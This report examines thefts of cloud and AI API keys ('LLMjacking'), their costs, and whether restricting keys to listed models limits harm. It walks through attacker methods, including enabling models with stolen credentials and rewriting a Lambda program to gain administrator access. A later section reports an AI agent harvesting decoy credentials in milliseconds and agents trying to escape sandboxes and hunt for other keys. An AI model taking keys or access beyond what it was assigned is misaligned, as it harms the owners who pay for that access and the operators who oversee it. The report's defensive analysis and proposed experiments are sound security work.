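On the night of 16 October 2026, somebody broke into part of OpenCode Console, a service that lets a team share access to AI models without giving each member the provider keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the intruder reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. Provider keys that customers had saved there may have leaked. OpenCode said the incident affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside provider.

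OpenCode connected the break-in to a large "distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which takes many calls, often to a very capable model. If that was the purpose, the most capable models would have been most valuable to the intruder. OpenCode didn't say in its statements which models the keys could call or whether anyone used the keys.

OpenCode emailed the affected users the next morning and notified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It could shut down its old system, but a leaked provider key would keep working until its owner or the provider disabled it. Safeguard, a software supply-chain security company, told users to check their accounts for unfamiliar models as well as unexpected charges. Checking for unfamiliar models works best when a company knows which models each key is supposed to use. Safeguard also recommended setting spending limits on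 the replacement keys and restricting them to particular projects.

### Stolen cloud accounts since 2024

Intruders were stealing cloud credentials to use AI models long before Artex. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the cloud-monitoring company Permiso, dates the first case at one of Permiso's clients to 20 February 2024. The security company Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking", after large language models. In the first cases Sysdig described, according to Malware News' *LLMjacking*, intruders tested stolen credentials against ten AI services. They ran no real prompts at this stage and only checked what each credential could do and what its quotas were.

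In 2024, Bedrock customers still had to enable each model before use, but intruders learned to do this themselves. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) includes a log of an intruder using a stolen credential to enable Jamba Instruct, an AI21 Labs model. Sysdig concluded that leaving models disabled "should not be considered a security measure."

This worked because the stolen credentials had permission to enable models as well as call them. A credential that could only call models would have been limited to those the customer had already enabled. Amazon dropped the enabling step for most models in October 2025, so access policies now have to limit which of those models a credential can call.

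Permiso ran an experiment to see what intruders would do. It set up an AWS account as a decoy, recorded every prompt and answer, and put the account's key in a file on GitHub:

- **25 June 2024.** Permiso published the key, and intruders tried it within minutes. AWS spotted the leak and warned Permiso the same day.
- **1 August.** AWS applied its standard quarantine for leaked keys, which did not block Bedrock at the time.
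- **5 August.** One intruder's calls increased sharply.
- **6 August.** AWS blocked the misuse, about 35 hours after the increase and 42 days after the first malicious use.

Over two days, the account served more than 75,000 calls, almost all for sexual role-play. Permiso thinks the intruder was running a chat service for other people. Intruders first checked whether a model was available. If it wasn't, they requested access, either filling in Amazon's form about the intended use or reusing one the customer had already submitted. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* quotes Amazon's objection that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice. A real customer might have revoked the key after the first warning, so a typical key may not last the 42 days that this neglected one did.

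In a break-in on 28 November 2025, the intruder escaped the stolen credential's limits by creating a key for an administrator. Sysdig found that the intruder started with test credentials left in public storage, which belonged to a user with access to Bedrock and to Lambda, a service that runs small programs. The intruder rewrote one of those programs to create that key, and had full control of the account within about eight minutes. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), a Japanese report on the case, lists nine models that the intruder then called.

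Limiting the models that the original user could call would not have stopped someone with an administrator's key. A rule set by the wider organisation could have, because an administrator of one account normally can't remove it. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* reports that AWS blamed the customer's misconfigured storage and recommended least privilege, among other measures. In this case, least privilege would have required restricting permission to rewrite programs as well as the choice of models.

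Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* describes an intruder with a stolen key that already had administrator privileges. The intruder used it to create a new identity, subscribed that identity to models through Amazon's marketplace, and began calling them. A model list on the stolen key would not have stopped the calls either, because they came from the new identity.

By early 2026, people were selling stolen access openly. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes a marketplace on Telegram and Discord that tested what each stolen connection could do and then resold it. Some buyers want models they cannot get legally. Sysdig's collection of prompts from 2024 included a university project by someone in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services. A stolen key gives these buyers access they can't buy from the model's maker, so a list that blocks the best models could make the key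 less useful to them.

### Which models the intruders used

Intruders did not always choose the most capable model. In Permiso's experience, they used Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle size in its family, more than any other Bedrock model. According to the FBI's alert on Artex, the attackers' own installations mostly ran DeepSeek's Flash models because these were cheap, good enough and would help with anything described as security testing. The intruder in the November 2025 case tried nine models, including the small Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4, the most capable Claude model among them. Two of the nine were Amazon models, one of which generated images.

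An intruder's first call can be to the cheapest model. ai.rud.is (2026), a site that tracks attackers with decoys, describes a program that posed as a web crawler and picked up a decoy AWS key. Ten seconds later, someone used the key to call Nova Micro, the smallest model in Amazon's Nova family, and AWS denied the request. The same thing had happened within ten seconds on another day, from another continent.

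The site suggests such a call may be a test before resale, an attempt to get cheap answers in bulk, or a check of what the key can do. If the email agent's key allowed only "small", a thief who tested it on "small" would get an answer and know the key worked. The list would protect the company only if the thief tried another model.

Cost depends on the model as well as the number of calls. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that someone stole a Google key from a team of three developers in Mexico in February 2026 and used it mainly for two Gemini 3 Pro services. The developers then deleted the exposed keys and turned off access to Gemini.

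| Case | Period | Cost | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | Three weeks | About $600,000 in free credits | About $28,600 |
| Mexican team, February 2026 | 48 hours | $82,314 | About $41,200 |
| Sysdig's estimate for Claude 2 | One day | More than $46,000 | More than $46,000 |
| Sysdig's estimate for Claude 3 Opus | One day | More than $100,000 | More than $100,000 |

Sysdig's figures are calculations of what heavy use could cost, not actual bills. Sysdig estimated that Claude 3 Opus cost two to three times as much as Claude 2, so an allowlist that included Claude 2 but not Opus would have cut the largest possible daily bill by half to two-thirds. Without a spending cap, that maximum would still be tens of thousands of dollars a day.

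The accounting and consulting firm KPMG points to a Google Cloud default that reportedly made the Mexican team's problem worse. When a customer enables Gemini, old keys for services such as Maps can gain access to it too. A developer may have published such a key years earlier, when it could do little harm. An explicit list of permitted services would have limited the old key to the services it was created for.

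### Agents acting on their own

The Artex agents used keys that didn't belong to them, but their operators had asked them to steal keys. A separate concern is that an agent might take a credential its operator never meant it to have, or switch to a stronger model, because doing so helps with its task.

Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), a Czech report on a study by AWS, describes an attacker that was probably an agent. It connected to a decoy server that offered tools for AI programs, including one that gave out cloud credentials. It used that tool correctly to take the decoy credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions. It tested them within ten seconds and later asked for a key to Bedrock. In all, it took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes.

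AWS has moderate confidence that no human was directing each step. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and an ordinary script couldn't have used them. But the agent was attacking the server, and whoever launched it probably wanted credentials. The case shows how quickly an agent can find and use a key, but it doesn't show that an agent given harmless work would do so.

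Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at AWS, says that agents stuck on an impossible task start trying absurd things, such as breaking out of their sandboxes and looking for other keys. He is describing agents that defenders use, so nobody had asked them to steal anything. But this is a general observation, and he doesn't give figures on how often it happens or say whether the agents used the keys they found.

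METR says an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked outside parties. That doesn't rule out milder behaviour, such as using a colleague's key or calling an unassigned model. The Claude Code accident exposed an engineer's access token but did not involve a switch to another model.

None of these incidents involves an agent that decided by itself to call a stronger model than its operator had assigned, but such calls could easily go unnoticed. If the email agent's key had no list of allowed models and the agent switched from "small" to "medium", the gateway would log an ordinary successful request, and the company might notice only a slightly higher bill. With a list, the gateway would refuse the request, and somebody could investigate the refusal.

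### The missing comparison

A single case can show that something is possible. Intruders have enabled models that their victims had left disabled, and an agent has handed its key to a stranger who asked for it. But single cases can't show how much harm model lists prevent, which depends on the difference between two rates:

**effect of a list = share of stolen keys without a list that lead to harm − share of stolen keys with a list that lead to harm**

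Nobody has published either rate. Most of these thefts became public because they were expensive or because a researcher had set a trap. A thief who steals a restricted key, gets a refusal and gives up leaves no large bill, and the owner may never learn of the theft. Published cases therefore probably underrepresent thefts in which a model restriction stopped the thief. They may also omit many thefts of unrestricted keys that caused little harm.

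Comparing the cases doesn't isolate the effect of refusing calls. Permiso's decoy answered 75,000 calls, while ai.rud.is describes one refused call for each stolen key. The refusals may explain part of that difference, but the cases are two years apart, the keys leaked in different ways and different people probably took them. METR's case has nothing to be compared with, since no similar organisation has reported losing a key that covered both public and unreleased models.

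Decoy keys would allow a fairer test. A researcher could leak many similar keys in the same kinds of places, restrict a random half to one small model, and let the other half call any model. The researcher would record which models the thieves requested, how much they used and whether they came back. Suppose thieves heavily used 30% of the unrestricted keys and 15% of the restricted ones. The researcher would need about 120 keys in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. That is feasible for a large company, since AWS already runs tens of thousands of decoy sensors.

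Agents that act on their own would need a separate test. An operator could give an agent a task too hard for its assigned model and a key that also works for stronger models, then count how often it switches without permission. Repeating the test with the key restricted to a list of models, and with other people's keys within reach, would show whether the agent gives up or looks for another key.
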